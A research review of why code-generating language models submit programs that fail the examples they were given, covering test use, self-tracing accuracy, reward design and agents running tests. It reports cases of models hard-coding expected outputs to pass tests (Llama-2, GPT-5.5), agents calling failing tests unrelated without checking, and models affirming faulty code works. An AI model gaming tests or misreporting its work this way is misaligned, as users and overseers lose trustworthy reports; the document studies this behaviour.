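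Maimon and colleagues suggest that a test may be more useful for checking a program if the model has not already used that test to write the program. This is plausible because a misreading of the example can affect both the program and the later check. A new test can also expose mistakes that the prompt gave the model no chance to avoid, so it can catch more faulty programs.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of having tests available while writing code. A model that never saw tests in its training prompts also had no chance to learn how to use them, which could partly explain its lower score. Giving one trained model both kinds of prompt would remove this difference in training, though the unfamiliar prompt might hurt its performance for other reasons.

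### Programs from examples alone

Removing the written description instead of the examples shows how much a model can work out from the examples alone. In *The First Prompt Counts the Most!*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 172 programming tasks, most of them adapted from HumanEval. The prompt gave the input and output types and a few inputs with their outputs. Every function was named "Puzzle", so the name didn't reveal what the function should do.

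The best of the six, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, wrote a program that satisfied all three given examples in 31% of single attempts. Given ten attempts, it succeeded at least once in 55% of cases. With ten examples instead of three, the rates fell to 27% and 45%. Satisfying all ten examples is harder than satisfying all three, so the decline does not show that the extra examples confused the model.

These failures are striking because a model can satisfy the examples by copying their outputs into the program. In one task, the function turned 17 into 34, 35 into 52 and −21 into −4, so the rule was to add 17. Llama-2, an older model from Meta, hard-coded the three answers and returned 0 for every other input. CodeLlama, a relative of Llama-2 with further training on code, produced a general formula that squared the input, subtracted 10 and took the remainder after dividing by 100. For an input of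 17, this gives 79 instead of the 34 shown in the prompt.

CodeLlama's attempt is closer to what a user would want, because Llama-2's conditions are useless for any number outside the examples. But checking CodeLlama's program against the examples, which takes one line of arithmetic, would have shown that it was wrong. Llama-2's program would have passed that check without solving the task. All six models sometimes wrote programs that copied the examples, so even GPT-4o-mini's 31% includes some of these programs.

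The written description affected these models' success far more than the examples did. With the usual description and some examples chosen by people, GPT-4o-mini wrote a correct program in 84% of single attempts. When it started with three examples and no description, it succeeded in 16%, even though Fu and colleagues gave it further examples over up to five rounds. Some of that difference is unavoidable because many rules can fit the same three examples. But this ambiguity can't explain why CodeLlama wrote programs that contradicted the examples themselves.

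### Reading the examples and checking against them

These experiments strongly support the idea that models use examples as a description of the task. Including tests changed the programs that models wrote even when the prompt told them not to use the tests, and the changes often matched specific details in the tests. There is less direct support for the idea that models under-use examples to check their programs, because of how most of the tested models work.

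Codex, GPT-4o-mini and the four open-weight models on BigCodeBench begin writing their programs with little or no reasoning beforehand. They have no complete program to check against the tests until the answer is ready to submit, so whatever they gained from the tests must have come almost entirely from reading them. Their failures show how much a model can gain from only reading the tests, but not whether a model with room to check its program would neglect to do so.

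GPT-5 nano and the version of CWM are better evidence, since both can reason before they answer. On BigCodeBench, GPT-5 nano gained 24.8 points from seeing all the tests, while the other four models gained 20.2 to 31.1, and it still failed about half of the tasks in a single attempt. If it checked its programs in its reasoning, the checks gave it no visible advantage. But it is only one small model, and it is unclear how much it reasoned before answering. The gain from filtering CWM's programs is more convincing, because it came from applying tests that the model already had.

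Even for these two models, the pass rates do not show what went wrong. Removing an example from the prompt takes away both a description of the task and a test to check the program against, so either loss could have caused the drop. A gain from filtering shows that some programs were still faulty, but not whether the model had tried to check them. Researchers have to read the reasoning that came before the program to find that out.

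## Why does the reasoning not catch the failure?

There are at least six reasons a model might submit a program that fails a public test. The table lists them roughly in the order they would arise.

| Possible cause | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The model does not check its finished program | Partly tested: researchers have counted checks, but not traces of final programs on supplied examples |
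| The model checks, but works out the wrong output | Tested directly |
| The model's errors lean toward the expected output | Conjecture for supplied examples, with tests of a related bias |
| The model notices a fault and submits the program anyway | Individual cases only |
| The model cannot find a better program | Tested, by sampling more programs |
| Training does not reward checking as such | True of the usual reward, but its effect on checking is conjecture |

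### How often models check their programs

Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, examined how five open-weight reasoning models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, reasoned through the same 230 Python tasks from CoderEval, a benchmark drawn from real software projects. Two annotators read the 1,150 records of reasoning and marked 15 kinds of step. The models made up test cases in 40% of the records for self-contained tasks, 32% for tasks that needed only Python's standard library, and below 11% for tasks that depended on other code in the same project.

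Even on the tasks that were easiest to test, most of the reasoning contained no test. These figures may understate how often models check public tests in a contest problem, because a public test supplies both an input and the correct output. The CoderEval prompts gave only a function's signature and description, so a model usually had to invent an input and work out the correct output before it could test anything.

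One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-7B, often planned a solution in its reasoning and wrote the code only in its final answer. A model that does this can compare its plan with the examples while reasoning, but it has no code to trace.

For contest problems, the closest thing to a count comes from Zou, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LiveOIBench*, a benchmark of 403 informatics olympiad problems. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to label eight kinds of behavior in reasoning, including checking a method on specific inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. Reasoning that led to correct solutions contained more of this checking than reasoning that led to incorrect ones, on easy, medium and hard problems alike. Similarly, of Halim and colleagues' 15 kinds of step, making up tests had the strongest positive correlation with correct code, though the correlation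 was weak.

Neither result proves that checking makes programs correct, since a model that already has a working method will find checking easier. The amount of checking is also a poor guide to a model's ability. Zou and colleagues found that stronger models devoted a smaller share of their reasoning to checking than weaker ones, and that GPT-OSS-120B's share fell on harder problems. The labels are imperfect. Of 313 reviewed manually, 86% were correct. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled a further 50 records, it agreed with the original labeling model less about checking than about any other group of behaviors.

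In one of the labeled records, GPT-OSS-120B made good use of the samples before it had any code. The task was to find a list of numbers with a given sum M, such that the counts of 1s in their binary forms combine to a given value K. The model guessed that a solution could exist only if K and the number of 1s in M were both odd or both even. Two samples fit the guess, but a third had a solution even though M was 33, which has two 1s in binary, and K was 5. The model then looked for a different method. Zou and colleagues' label covers checks like this one, so their counts do not measure how often a model traces its final program.

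Maimon and colleagues provide better evidence that models leave their ability to check unused. They trained a CWM model both to solve problems and to predict what programs print. On DMC, 66.7% of its first programs passed the public tests, compared with 74.7% for CWM RL, which they trained only to solve problems, so learning to simulate code did not by itself lead to better first programs. Separate prompts then told the model to simulate its program on each public test and to submit or fix it. By the end, the model had replaced about half of the programs that had failed a public test with ones that passed. In those cases, it had the ability it needed but had not used it in its first response. However, the model's training had included a second turn for repairs, which may have made a careful first answer less important.

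### How accurately models trace their own programs

Maimon and colleagues measured simulation directly by giving models programs the models had written, along with the public test inputs, and asking what the programs would print. The jointly trained models had received rewards for both correct predictions and correct programs.

| Model | DMC, one prediction | DMC, at least one of five | LCB-IO, one prediction | LCB-IO, at least one of five |
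|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWM, released version | 57.7% | 80.4% | 68.6% | 87.9% |
| CWM, jointly trained | 80.2% | 87.2% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, jointly trained | 68.4% | 83.1% | 76.5% | 87.1% |

The released CWM got the output wrong in about four of every ten predictions on DMC, although Meta had trained it on records of program execution. At least one of five predictions was right 80.4% of the time, so many of these errors were slips. Joint training removed about half of the errors on a single prediction. The remaining errors matter more when a problem has several examples. If errors are independent, the released model would predict both outputs of a two-example problem correctly only 33% of the time (0.577²), compared with 64% for the jointly trained model. A model that simulates this badly will wrongly flag many correct programs.

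These averages are also a poor measure of how many faulty programs a model would catch. Someone who ignored the code and repeated the expected output would be right about every passing program. At the released CWM's public pass rates, that approach would be roughly 61% accurate on DMC and 71% on LCB-IO, slightly better than the model's own 57.7% and 68.6%, without catching a single failure. Accuracy on failing programs alone would be a better measure, but Maimon and colleagues do not report it.

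*ReMind* (Gao, Peng and Ren, 2025) tested how well models simulate their own code, using only correct programs. The researchers kept the 152 HumanEval problems and 328 LiveCodeBench problems that all five models had solved, then asked each model to predict the outputs of its own solutions. A program counted as a success only if the model correctly predicted the output of every test.

| Problem set | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1, low effort | o1, high effort |
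|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 55.3% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 96.1% | 97.4% |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.1% | 48.8% | 57.3% | 61.6% | 64.0% |

A model may therefore be able to write a correct program but not trace it. The LiveCodeBench scores understate accuracy per test, though, because each program had 14.6 tests on average and one error was enough to fail it. With high reasoning effort, OpenAI's o1 failed on 36% of programs. Its accuracy per test was somewhere between 64%, if it got every test wrong on those programs, and about 97.5%, if it made only one error on each. These scores therefore can't be compared directly with those of Maimon and colleagues, which count each prediction separately.

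The mistakes can be elementary. One HumanEval function counts the numbers in a list that are greater than 10 and whose first and last digits are both odd. DeepSeek-V3 wrote it correctly, then traced it on a list containing −33. The program checks whether a number is greater than 10 before taking its absolute value to read the digits. In its trace, the model took the absolute value first, so it accepted −33 as greater than 10 and counted 4 numbers instead of 3.

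The evidence doesn't support the idea that a model overlooks mistakes in a program because it wrote the program itself. Gao and colleagues found that every model traced its own correct programs more accurately than those of the other models. DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.5% on its own HumanEval programs and between 48.7% and 55.3% on the other models' programs. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) found no sign that models did worse on their own faulty programs than on those of other models.

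### Errors that lean toward the right answer

Gu and colleagues studied "counterfeits", their term for wrong programs that pass a weak check, such as a small share of the tests. They collected counterfeits from three open-weight code models, then asked several models to predict each program's output on a given input. The prompt did not include the problem statement or its examples.

The models were much less accurate at predicting a program's output when that output was wrong than when it was right. All except GPT-4 frequently gave the output that a correct program would have produced, in some cases more often than the true output. GPT-4 made this error less often. In one case, a function named `correct_bracketing` began by returning False for any string that contained a closing bracket, so it had to return False for "()". GPT-4 noted the closing bracket but reasoned that the condition did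 not apply because the bracket came after an opening one. The code makes no such exception, so GPT-4 had followed what a bracket checker should do instead of the code it was given.

An error of this kind does far more harm than a random slip, because it makes a failing program appear to pass. Suppose that 56% of programs pass an example, which is close to Qwen3-32B's public pass rate on DMC, and that the simulator confirms 86% of the passing ones. The 86% comes from the accuracy of a trained version of CWM in predicting the outputs of Qwen3-32B's programs, an average over passing and failing programs that serves here as an approximation. The chance that a confirmed program really passes is then

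P(passes | confirmed) = (0.56 × 0.86) / (0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × w)

where w is the share of failing programs that the simulator wrongly confirms. No study reports w, so the values in the table are assumptions. The counts are for 1,000 programs.

| Assumed value of w | Passing programs confirmed | Failing programs confirmed | Share of confirmed programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 482 | 22 | 96% |
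| 50% | 482 | 220 | 69% |
| 86% | 482 | 378 | 56% |

If the simulator wrongly confirms 5% of failing programs, the check is very informative. If it confirms 50% of them, nearly a third of the confirmed programs fail the example. At 86%, it confirms failing programs as often as passing ones, so a confirmed program has the same 56% chance of passing as before the check.

A low value is plausible when errors are random and outputs are long, because a mistake will rarely produce exactly the expected text, but it is less plausible when the answer is a single YES or NO. The results on DMC set an upper limit for the CWM model that simulated its programs before submitting them. It eventually replaced about 51% of its failing first programs with passing ones, so it can have submitted at most 49% of them unchanged.

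Maimon and colleagues deliberately left the correct outputs, and the reasoning behind the program, out of that model's simulation prompt. In an ordinary response, both are in the context. If models lean toward the correct answer even when they have to infer it from the code, including it in the context could plausibly make the bias worse. This is a conjecture, because Maimon and colleagues report no version of the experiment with the expected outputs included. Gu and colleagues' results also come from older models, which did little or no reasoning of the kind that current models do.

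### Faults that a model notices and submits anyway

A model can identify a possible error in its code and still submit the code unchanged. In one record that Halim and colleagues print, Qwen3-1.7B wrote that its code might parse a time incorrectly, called it "the best I can do under time constraints" and submitted it, although the prompt had set no time limit.

Gu and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked GPT-4 whether given programs were correct. One program was supposed to count consonants but recognized only lowercase ones. GPT-4 pointed this out but still judged the program correct, assuming that capital letters would not matter. One of the examples in the problem contradicted that assumption, and the program failed it.

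Models say that their code works much more often than they make admissions like these, but their assurances are weak evidence that it does. Halim and colleagues found that the models consistently ended their reasoning by affirming that the program met the requirements. Qwen3-14B, for example, tested a program that converts file sizes to bytes. For 1.5 gigabytes, it calculated 1,990,659,072 bytes and marked the test as passed, but the correct figure is 1,610,612,736. The model had calculated both the expected output and the program's result itself, so the same arithmetic error could affect both. A public test guards against this because its expected output comes from the problem's author.

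Submitting a doubtful program can also be sensible. In the calculation above, the simulator rejects 78 passing programs out of 1,000, along with 418 failing ones if w is 5% or 220 if w is 50%. A rejected program therefore still has a 16% to 26% chance of passing the example. A model that has no better program loses nothing by submitting it, because the grader treats a wrong program the same as a missing one. Some models submit no solution instead. Zou and colleagues attribute the many compilation errors of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of GPT-OSS-120B, to its tendency to give no solution when it expects to run out of room for reasoning.

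The published cases show that models sometimes submit programs after identifying faults in them, but such cases could be rare. No one appears to have counted how often models submit a program after finding that it fails a supplied example.

### Failures with no better program available

Even a perfect check can only show a model that its program is wrong. On 21.0% of DMC problems, Qwen3-32B produced no passing program in ten attempts.

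Repairing a program can be harder than writing a new one. Gu and colleagues told models that a counterfeit was wrong, without saying which test it failed, and asked them to fix it. For most problems, the repair succeeded less often than a fresh attempt. Even in the best result, from DeepSeek-Coder on HumanEval, repair beat a fresh attempt on only 35 of 81 problems. A model that checks its program against an example has more information, because a mismatch shows it a failing input and the correct output.

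In the olympiad record described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B considered lists of three or more numbers, judged that searching them would take too much computation, and wrote that, "given time", it could look for pairs. It planned to report that no solution existed if it found no pair. It had used the samples to discard one wrong idea, but it still ended with a method it had reason to think was incomplete.

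### What the training reward pays for

The usual reward penalizes a failed public test no more than a failed private one. For example, suppose four of 16 responses to a problem pass every test. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. DeepSeek's formula then gives each passing response an advantage of +1.73 and each failing response −0.58, whichever tests it failed.

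A response that ignored the example and failed it gets −0.58, the same as one that traced the example, fixed a mistake and then failed an obscure private test. If all 16 responses fail, every reward equals the mean, so training reinforces none of them over the others, even if some checked carefully.

Training should still reinforce a habit of tracing examples if that habit often leads to correct programs, because a program must pass the public tests to earn the reward. Training on contest problems raised CWM's public pass rate, though the increase could have come from better checking, better first drafts or both.

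Zou and colleagues criticize current training for relying mainly on correctness as the reward, though their concern is that it neglects speed and memory use. Maimon and colleagues came closer to rewarding the check itself by giving +1 for a correct output prediction and −1 for a wrong one. This made simulation more accurate, but it rewarded predictions in a separate task, not their use while solving a problem. Testing whether the reward causes models to neglect the supplied tests would require training two otherwise identical models and penalizing one more for failing a public test than for failing a private one. Without such a comparison, the causal claim is an inference from how the reward works.

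### Prompts that ask for verification

General instructions to check their work have had little effect on models, which suggests that neglecting to check is not the whole problem. Zou and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-120B a prompt that told it to prioritize correctness and to verify its reasoning carefully before answering. It solved 45.7% of the problems, compared with 47.3% under the default prompt, and three other prompts gave results between those figures. However, the benchmark normally keeps the best of eight programs for each problem, which could hide an improvement in single submissions.

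Halim and colleagues also told their five models to write their own comprehensive unit tests before the code. All five improved, but only by one to five tasks out of 230, and the team warned that chance could explain gains this small.

In *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, Wu and Yao (2025) got larger gains by giving the model a complete program to examine. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, their prompt included one test. After the model wrote a program, they used a second prompt to show it that program, tell it to check whether the program satisfied the task, and ask for a final version. For comparison, they tried an alternative second prompt that included the model's earlier reasoning and asked the model to reflect and refine.

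| Procedure on MBPP | Qwen2.5 model | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 70.0% | 56.8% |
| Second answer, with earlier program and reasoning in view | 71.8% | 56.2% |
| Second answer, after checking the earlier program alone | 74.8% | 61.5% |
| Two independent programs, at least one correct | 75.9% | 62.6% |

Checking the program alone added nearly five points for both models. The single answer produced this way was almost as likely to be correct as the better of two independent programs. Also showing the earlier reasoning removed most or all of the gain, which fits the idea that a check works better when the original reasoning is hidden. But the two prompts were also worded differently, so the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

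These were not reasoning models, and the prompt asked them to check the program against the task in general, not to trace the test. Wu and Yao also found that asking for verification first sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one, especially with small models. In some of these cases the model missed the conflict between the answer and the problem, and in others it found the conflict but did not use it in the rest of its reasoning.

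Maimon and colleagues ran the experiment closest to asking a model to trace its program on the examples. They gave Qwen3-32B and the released CWM the same sequence of prompts as their own model, asking each to write a program, simulate it on each public test, then submit or fix it. They had not trained either of these two models for the procedure. The table compares the share of problems solved with this procedure, judged on all tests, with the share solved by a single ordinary response.

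| Model and set | Pass@1, ordinary | Pass@1, with simulation | Pass@10, ordinary | Pass@10, with simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, DMC | 44.7% | 34.1% | 66.0% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, LCB-IO | 58.6% | 38.5% | 72.2% | 72.1% |
| CWM, DMC | 49.0% | 44.2% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
| CWM, LCB-IO | 57.4% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 70.3% |

Asking for the check lowered single-submission scores by up to 20 points. Scores over ten attempts barely moved, so the models could still solve about as many problems, but less reliably. False alarms would produce this pattern, because a model that mispredicts the output of a correct program has a reason to rewrite the program. When the researchers read the responses, they saw models struggling to predict outputs and ignoring feedback. They do not report how often each happened, or whether other problems, such as badly formatted answers, contributed to the drop.

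Directly asking these two models to check did not help, so neglect cannot be the whole explanation for their failures. Inaccurate simulation is the best-supported cause. It may matter less for stronger models, which trace code more accurately and could gain more from a simple instruction to trace the examples. None of these experiments gave a reasoning model that instruction within a single response and then measured how many of its submissions still failed the examples.

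## Does the failure persist when the model can run the tests?

Some models neglect the supplied tests even when they have a terminal and could run their program instead of tracing it in text. Others run the tests, see a failure and submit anyway. If inaccurate tracing were the only reason models submit programs that fail the examples, a terminal would end the problem except where the model can't write a passing program.

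### One hundred problems with a test runner

In *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026) studied why models spend more tokens in some programming languages than in others, but their set-up also shows whether models use the test cases they are given. They drew 100 contest problems at random from LiveCodeBench and had five models attempt each one in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, for a total of 2,000 sessions. Three of the models have open weights: Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, Alibaba's 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2. The other two are OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

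Each problem came as a small folder with all of its tests, usually about 22, and a script that ran the program on every test and printed PASS or FAIL. There were no private tests. The prompt included the exact command for the script, the sentence "These are the only tests I care about" and an instruction to submit as soon as the script reported success. A session ended when the model submitted, used up 40 turns or reached ten minutes.

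Wu and colleagues also tested every version of the program that a model saved, including those the model had not tested. This let them tell when a model first had a passing program and whether the model had tested that version. The table gives their counts for the open-weight models, totaled across the four languages, with 400 sessions per model.

| Model | Sessions that ended in a submission | Model saw its program pass | Model had a passing program but never saw it pass | Median tokens written after seeing a pass |
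|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 291 | 272 | 44 | 698 to 3,066, depending on language |
| Qwen | 311 | 311 | 4 | 82 to 87 |
| GLM | 304 | 298 | 7 | 66 to 79 |

GLM ran the supplied tests, saw them pass and stopped. With a test runner, Qwen seems to have stopped submitting failing programs. Its first two counts match in each of the four languages, so it very probably submitted only after seeing a pass. Its other sessions ran out of time or turns.

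Gemma did not always run the tests when it could. In 44 sessions, it wrote a passing program but never saw it pass, and in 43 of those it never ran the test script. In the Python sessions among these, it typically had a correct program after one turn, then wrote about 45,500 more tokens over the next ten turns or so. Gemma also submitted programs it had not seen pass. In Python, it made 82 submissions but saw a pass in only 68 sessions, so at least 14 submissions came without one. Including Java and Rust, the minimum is 27 of 291 submissions. Some of those programs were correct anyway.

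Gemma and Qwen also both tended to rewrite programs that already worked. In over 70% of cases where either model replaced one passing program with another, it had not run a test first. Both models often questioned their programs by going back over the sample inputs or inventing their own, when they could have checked by running the script.

On one problem from the contest site AtCoder, Gemma had a correct Python program by its second turn. It then treated the logic as wrong and kept revising, at one point changing the recursion limit of a program that used no recursion. It tested its changes on inputs it made up, never ran the supplied tests, and ran out of time without submitting.

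In another session, Gemma could run the tests but still submitted a broken program after writing one that passed them all. It worried that the passing program "might be too slow for the given constraints" and wrote a faster version, which failed every test. Gemma repaired that version, then broke it again with a further change and submitted it. The script already enforced a time limit of ten seconds per test, so the passing run had shown that the original program was fast enough.

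### How much of the work was checking

To see what the models were doing, Wu and colleagues divided each session into spans, each running from one saved version of the program to the next. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave each span one of twelve labels, and the researchers reviewed the labels by hand. The table shows the share of spans labeled "verify", where the model was checking whether its solution was correct.

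| Model | Python | Java | Rust | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 19% | 27% | 24% | 7% |
| Qwen | 29% | 27% | 29% | 12% |
| GLM | 50% | 49% | 48% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 49% | 49% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 45% | 46% | 43% |

A model that writes its program once, runs the tests and submits has a share of about 50%, with one span for writing and one for checking. GLM, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet mostly worked this way. Every extra rewrite lowers the share, so the lower shares for Gemma and Qwen do not mean that they checked each version half as often. Gemma's share in OCaml was 7% partly because 92% of its failed OCaml versions did not compile, so most of its effort went into the syntax of the language.

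GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also stopped soon after their first passing version. GPT-5.5 wrote a median of 42 to 44 more tokens and Sonnet 96 to 136, including the message that submitted the program. In Python, GPT-5.5's first saved version already passed everything in 90 sessions, so running the tests only confirmed that it was right. The OCaml sessions show more about how GPT-5.5 uses a failed test, because 27 of them began with a version that failed. It still reached a passing program in 97% of all its OCaml sessions.

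In two sessions, both on the same problem, GPT-5.5 responded to a failed test by hard-coding its answer. The model had worked out a nearly correct rule, but one of the supplied tests contradicted it, so the model added a condition that recognized that test's input and returned the expected output. It had checked its program, but it did not treat the mismatch as evidence that its rule was wrong. Wu and colleagues found no other such cases in the 2,000 sessions, after using a language model to search for suspicious programs and inspecting every one it flagged.

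### Limits of the experiment

Wu and colleagues ran no sessions without the test script, so their results do not show how many failures it prevented. They also supplied the full set of tests, whereas an ordinary prompt has one to four examples. A model might be more likely to use 22 tests it is explicitly told to run than two examples at the end of a problem statement.

Gemma and Qwen were limited to 6,000 tokens of reasoning, apparently per turn, because Gemma's median session contained more than that in every language. A model that reaches even a per-turn limit may start saving code before it has finished planning, which would produce many untested versions. Both models did plan inside their programs. For one problem, Qwen wrote 35 lines of Java and 3,439 lines of comments. But the limit does not by itself explain why Gemma did not use the script, because Qwen had the same limit and almost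 always got a passing run before it submitted.

The ten-minute limit also cut many sessions short, including 87 of Gemma's and 96 of GLM's. All five models used the same simple agent program, mini-swe-agent, with the same prompt. A different prompt might have led Gemma to run the tests more often.

### o4-mini with and without a terminal

*LiveCodeBench Pro* offers older and less direct evidence. Without tools, o4-mini's rise from 1793 with one attempt to 2334 with ten still left it well short of the 2719 that OpenAI had reported for the model with a terminal and several attempts. Zheng and colleagues conjecture that tools explain most of the remaining gap of roughly 400 points. They define the chance that a model with rating r solves a problem of difficulty d as

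P(solves) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

A model rated 2334 has a 50% chance of solving a problem of difficulty 2334, while a model rated 2719 would solve it about 90% of the time.

The gap is hard to interpret because the two ratings come from different evaluations. OpenAI may have used a different reasoning setting, different problems and a different number of attempts. Zheng and colleagues note that some developers calculate ratings as if the model typed its answer instantly, which adds 200 to 300 points. They do not say whether OpenAI did this, but if it did, that could account for most of the gap.

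Even if the 400-point gain is real, not all of it would come from checking the examples. According to the same analysis, a terminal helps o4-mini in three ways. The model can compile its program and run it on the examples, which exposes syntax errors and simple logic errors. It can also write a slow but reliable solution and compare the two programs on thousands of random inputs. Finally, it can solve small cases by brute force and look for a pattern that suggests the right method. The last two techniques can help it solve problems where the examples would have been no use.

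Without tools, o4-mini at high effort produced what Zheng and colleagues call an unprecedented number of programs that did not compile. They suggest that reinforcement learning may have made the model too confident in its guesses. They also suggest that the model may have relied on a compiler during training to catch small errors, so it was under little pressure to write clean code unaided.

The second idea could also apply to the examples. A model trained with a terminal can learn to run every example without learning to trace one by hand, and then fail when an evaluation provides no terminal. This would help explain why strong models submit programs that fail the examples in their prompts. It remains a conjecture, because testing it would require two models that differ only in whether they had a compiler during training, which Zheng and colleagues did not have.

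### Agents in real repositories

Coding agents, models that edit files and run commands over many turns, now do much of their work in existing software projects. A project usually includes a test suite that the agent can run at any time. The benchmarks use private tests to check whether the agent has added the requested behavior and kept the old behavior intact.

Agents in 2026 almost always run some tests before they finish. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, examined 55,487 submissions by ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on requests derived from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agents had run a test command before 97% of their submissions, and the rate was at least 90% for every model. In a separate sample of 600 submissions by five models, half of which had failed the private tests, the agents had run tests from the project's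 own suite in 85% of the failed submissions and 80% of the successful ones, so skipping the supplied tests does not explain the difference in outcome.

Some open-weight models test more than they need to. *Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue et al., 2026) found that Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands after the project's tests first passed, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. In mini-swe-agent, it then submitted the code it already had in 80% to 87% of those sessions. The agent's standard prompt asks the model to test edge cases before finishing, which accounts for some of the extra work.

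Even when agents can run tests, some failed sessions involve little or no testing. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) classified agents' failed sessions on command-line tasks. In 12.9% of them, the agent finished its code and ended the session without checking it. In another 29.5%, it never ran the standard Python test tool and relied on a few easy cases it had picked itself. A language model assigned these categories, and they cover only failed sessions, so they are weak evidence of how often agents skip tests overall.

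### Agents that see a failure and stop

Agents sometimes submit a solution after running a test that still fails. In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions that Cuadron and Gupta sampled (14.3%), the agent's output named a test that later failed in grading, and the last mention of that test reported a failure. The true figure is probably higher because agents often print only a summary of their test results. In the larger set of 55,487 submissions, 8.6% failed the private tests for their request. If the same 14.3% applied to those failures, about one in 80 of all submissions would have been made with a relevant test still reported as failing in the agent's output. That is far below the rates at which models without a terminal fail the examples in contest problems, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

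*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) examined what agents said about such failures. Ten agents each built 73 software features in 263 stages, and 367 of the 2,630 stages (14%) ended with a failing test. In 321 of those 367 stages, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it started. The agent could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 of the 321.

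These dismissals were sometimes right. Stages that ended on a failing test still passed the private tests for the new behavior 45.2% of the time, compared with 52.7% for stages that ended on a passing one. Large projects often contain tests that were already broken or that cannot run in the agent's environment. The agents' mistake was that they rarely found out whether a failure had one of these causes or came from their own code. A model has much less reason to doubt a contest example, since a wrong output nearly always means the program is wrong.

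Time pressure does not explain the early stops either. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) gave nine models sequences of large programming jobs, with two to four hours for each step. Many steps included public checks the agent could run. In 26% of the failed steps, the agent reported specific failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Agents cited the time limit as a reason for stopping in only 3% of their reports on failed steps. The 26% includes steps where the agent reported only missing features, so the share with ignored test failures is smaller.

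Models can be especially tempted to submit a program that fails only a few tests. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, describes a session in which Claude Opus 4.7 was writing a C compiler. The model saw that its program passed 778 of the 780 visible tests and submitted it as final. The submission received no credit because the grader required all 780 to pass. Unlike most of the agents in *Multi-step SWE*, this one was close to the end of its budget and may not have had time to fix the last two failures.

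### Ability and habit as causes

Gemma's behavior is the clearest evidence that habit can itself be a cause. Gemma had a script that did the simulation for it, instructions to run that script, and turns to spare, so poor simulation cannot explain why it ignored the tests. GLM, GPT-5.5 and Sonnet showed little sign of this neglect, so it may be limited to smaller models.

The results for those three models fit the explanation that models check their programs when checking takes little effort and they can do it reliably. In the sessions of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, "verify" spans made up only 2% to 3% of the tokens the models wrote. Tracing a program by hand takes far more tokens and is often inaccurate, so a model that skips it may lose little. Qwen3-32B scored lower when it had to simulate its programs before submitting.

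However, a model that has learned to run tests may not have learned to trace them in its reasoning. The high rates of testing in repositories show that agents have learned to run a test command before they finish, but the same models, without a terminal, might not go back to the examples and work through their final program line by line.

The agents that dismissed failing tests saw their program's real output and explained it away. A model that distrusts the result of an actual run has even more reason to distrust its own trace of the code, which could be wrong. So even a model that simulated its code perfectly would probably still fail some of the given examples, unless it also learned to treat a mismatch as a reason to keep working.

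## How much is gained by checking several candidates against the examples?

A model without a terminal can still check programs against the examples. It can write several for the same problem, work out in text what each would print on each example, and submit the one that seems to get the most right. Maimon and colleagues call this procedure best@k, where k is the number of programs. It raised their models' accuracy by a few points, even though the examples were already in the prompt when the models wrote the programs.

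### Five programs and three tests

The model first answers the same prompt k times, each time from scratch. It then predicts the output of every program on every public test. Comparing these predictions with the expected outputs gives each program a count of matches, and the program with the highest count goes to the grader. If several programs share the highest count, the procedure picks one of them at random. In symbols:

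submitted program = the s in S with the largest value of Σ_t 1[M(s, in_t) = out_t]

Here S is the set of k programs, in_t and out_t are the input and expected output of test t, and M(s, in_t) is the output the model predicts for program s on input in_t. The bracket equals 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they differ. The table shows invented predictions for five programs and three tests.

| Program | Test 1 (expected 6) | Test 2 (expected −1) | Test 3 (expected 15) | Matches |
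|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| B | 6 | −1 | 15 | 3 |
| C | 5 | −1 | 14 | 1 |
| D | 6 | −1 | 15 | 3 |
| E | 6 | −1 | 12 | 2 |

B and D tie, so each has a 50% chance of being submitted. Suppose two of the predictions are wrong because, on the third test, D actually prints 12 and E prints 15. Suppose also that B and E are correct on the private tests. The mistake about E does no harm here, because B is still available. The mistake about D is harmful because a wrong program now has a 50% chance of being submitted. If the procedure ran the programs instead of simulating them, B and E would tie and the submission would be correct either way.

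To estimate best@k, researchers usually draw more than k programs and average over all the groups of k they could have drawn. Maimon and colleagues use a formula from Hassid, Remez and colleagues (2024), in *The Larger the Better?*. It sorts the n programs by the selection rule and sets pass_i to 1 if the program in place i is correct:

rank-score@k = [Σ C(n − i, k − 1) × pass_i] / C(n, k), with i running from 1 to n − k + 1

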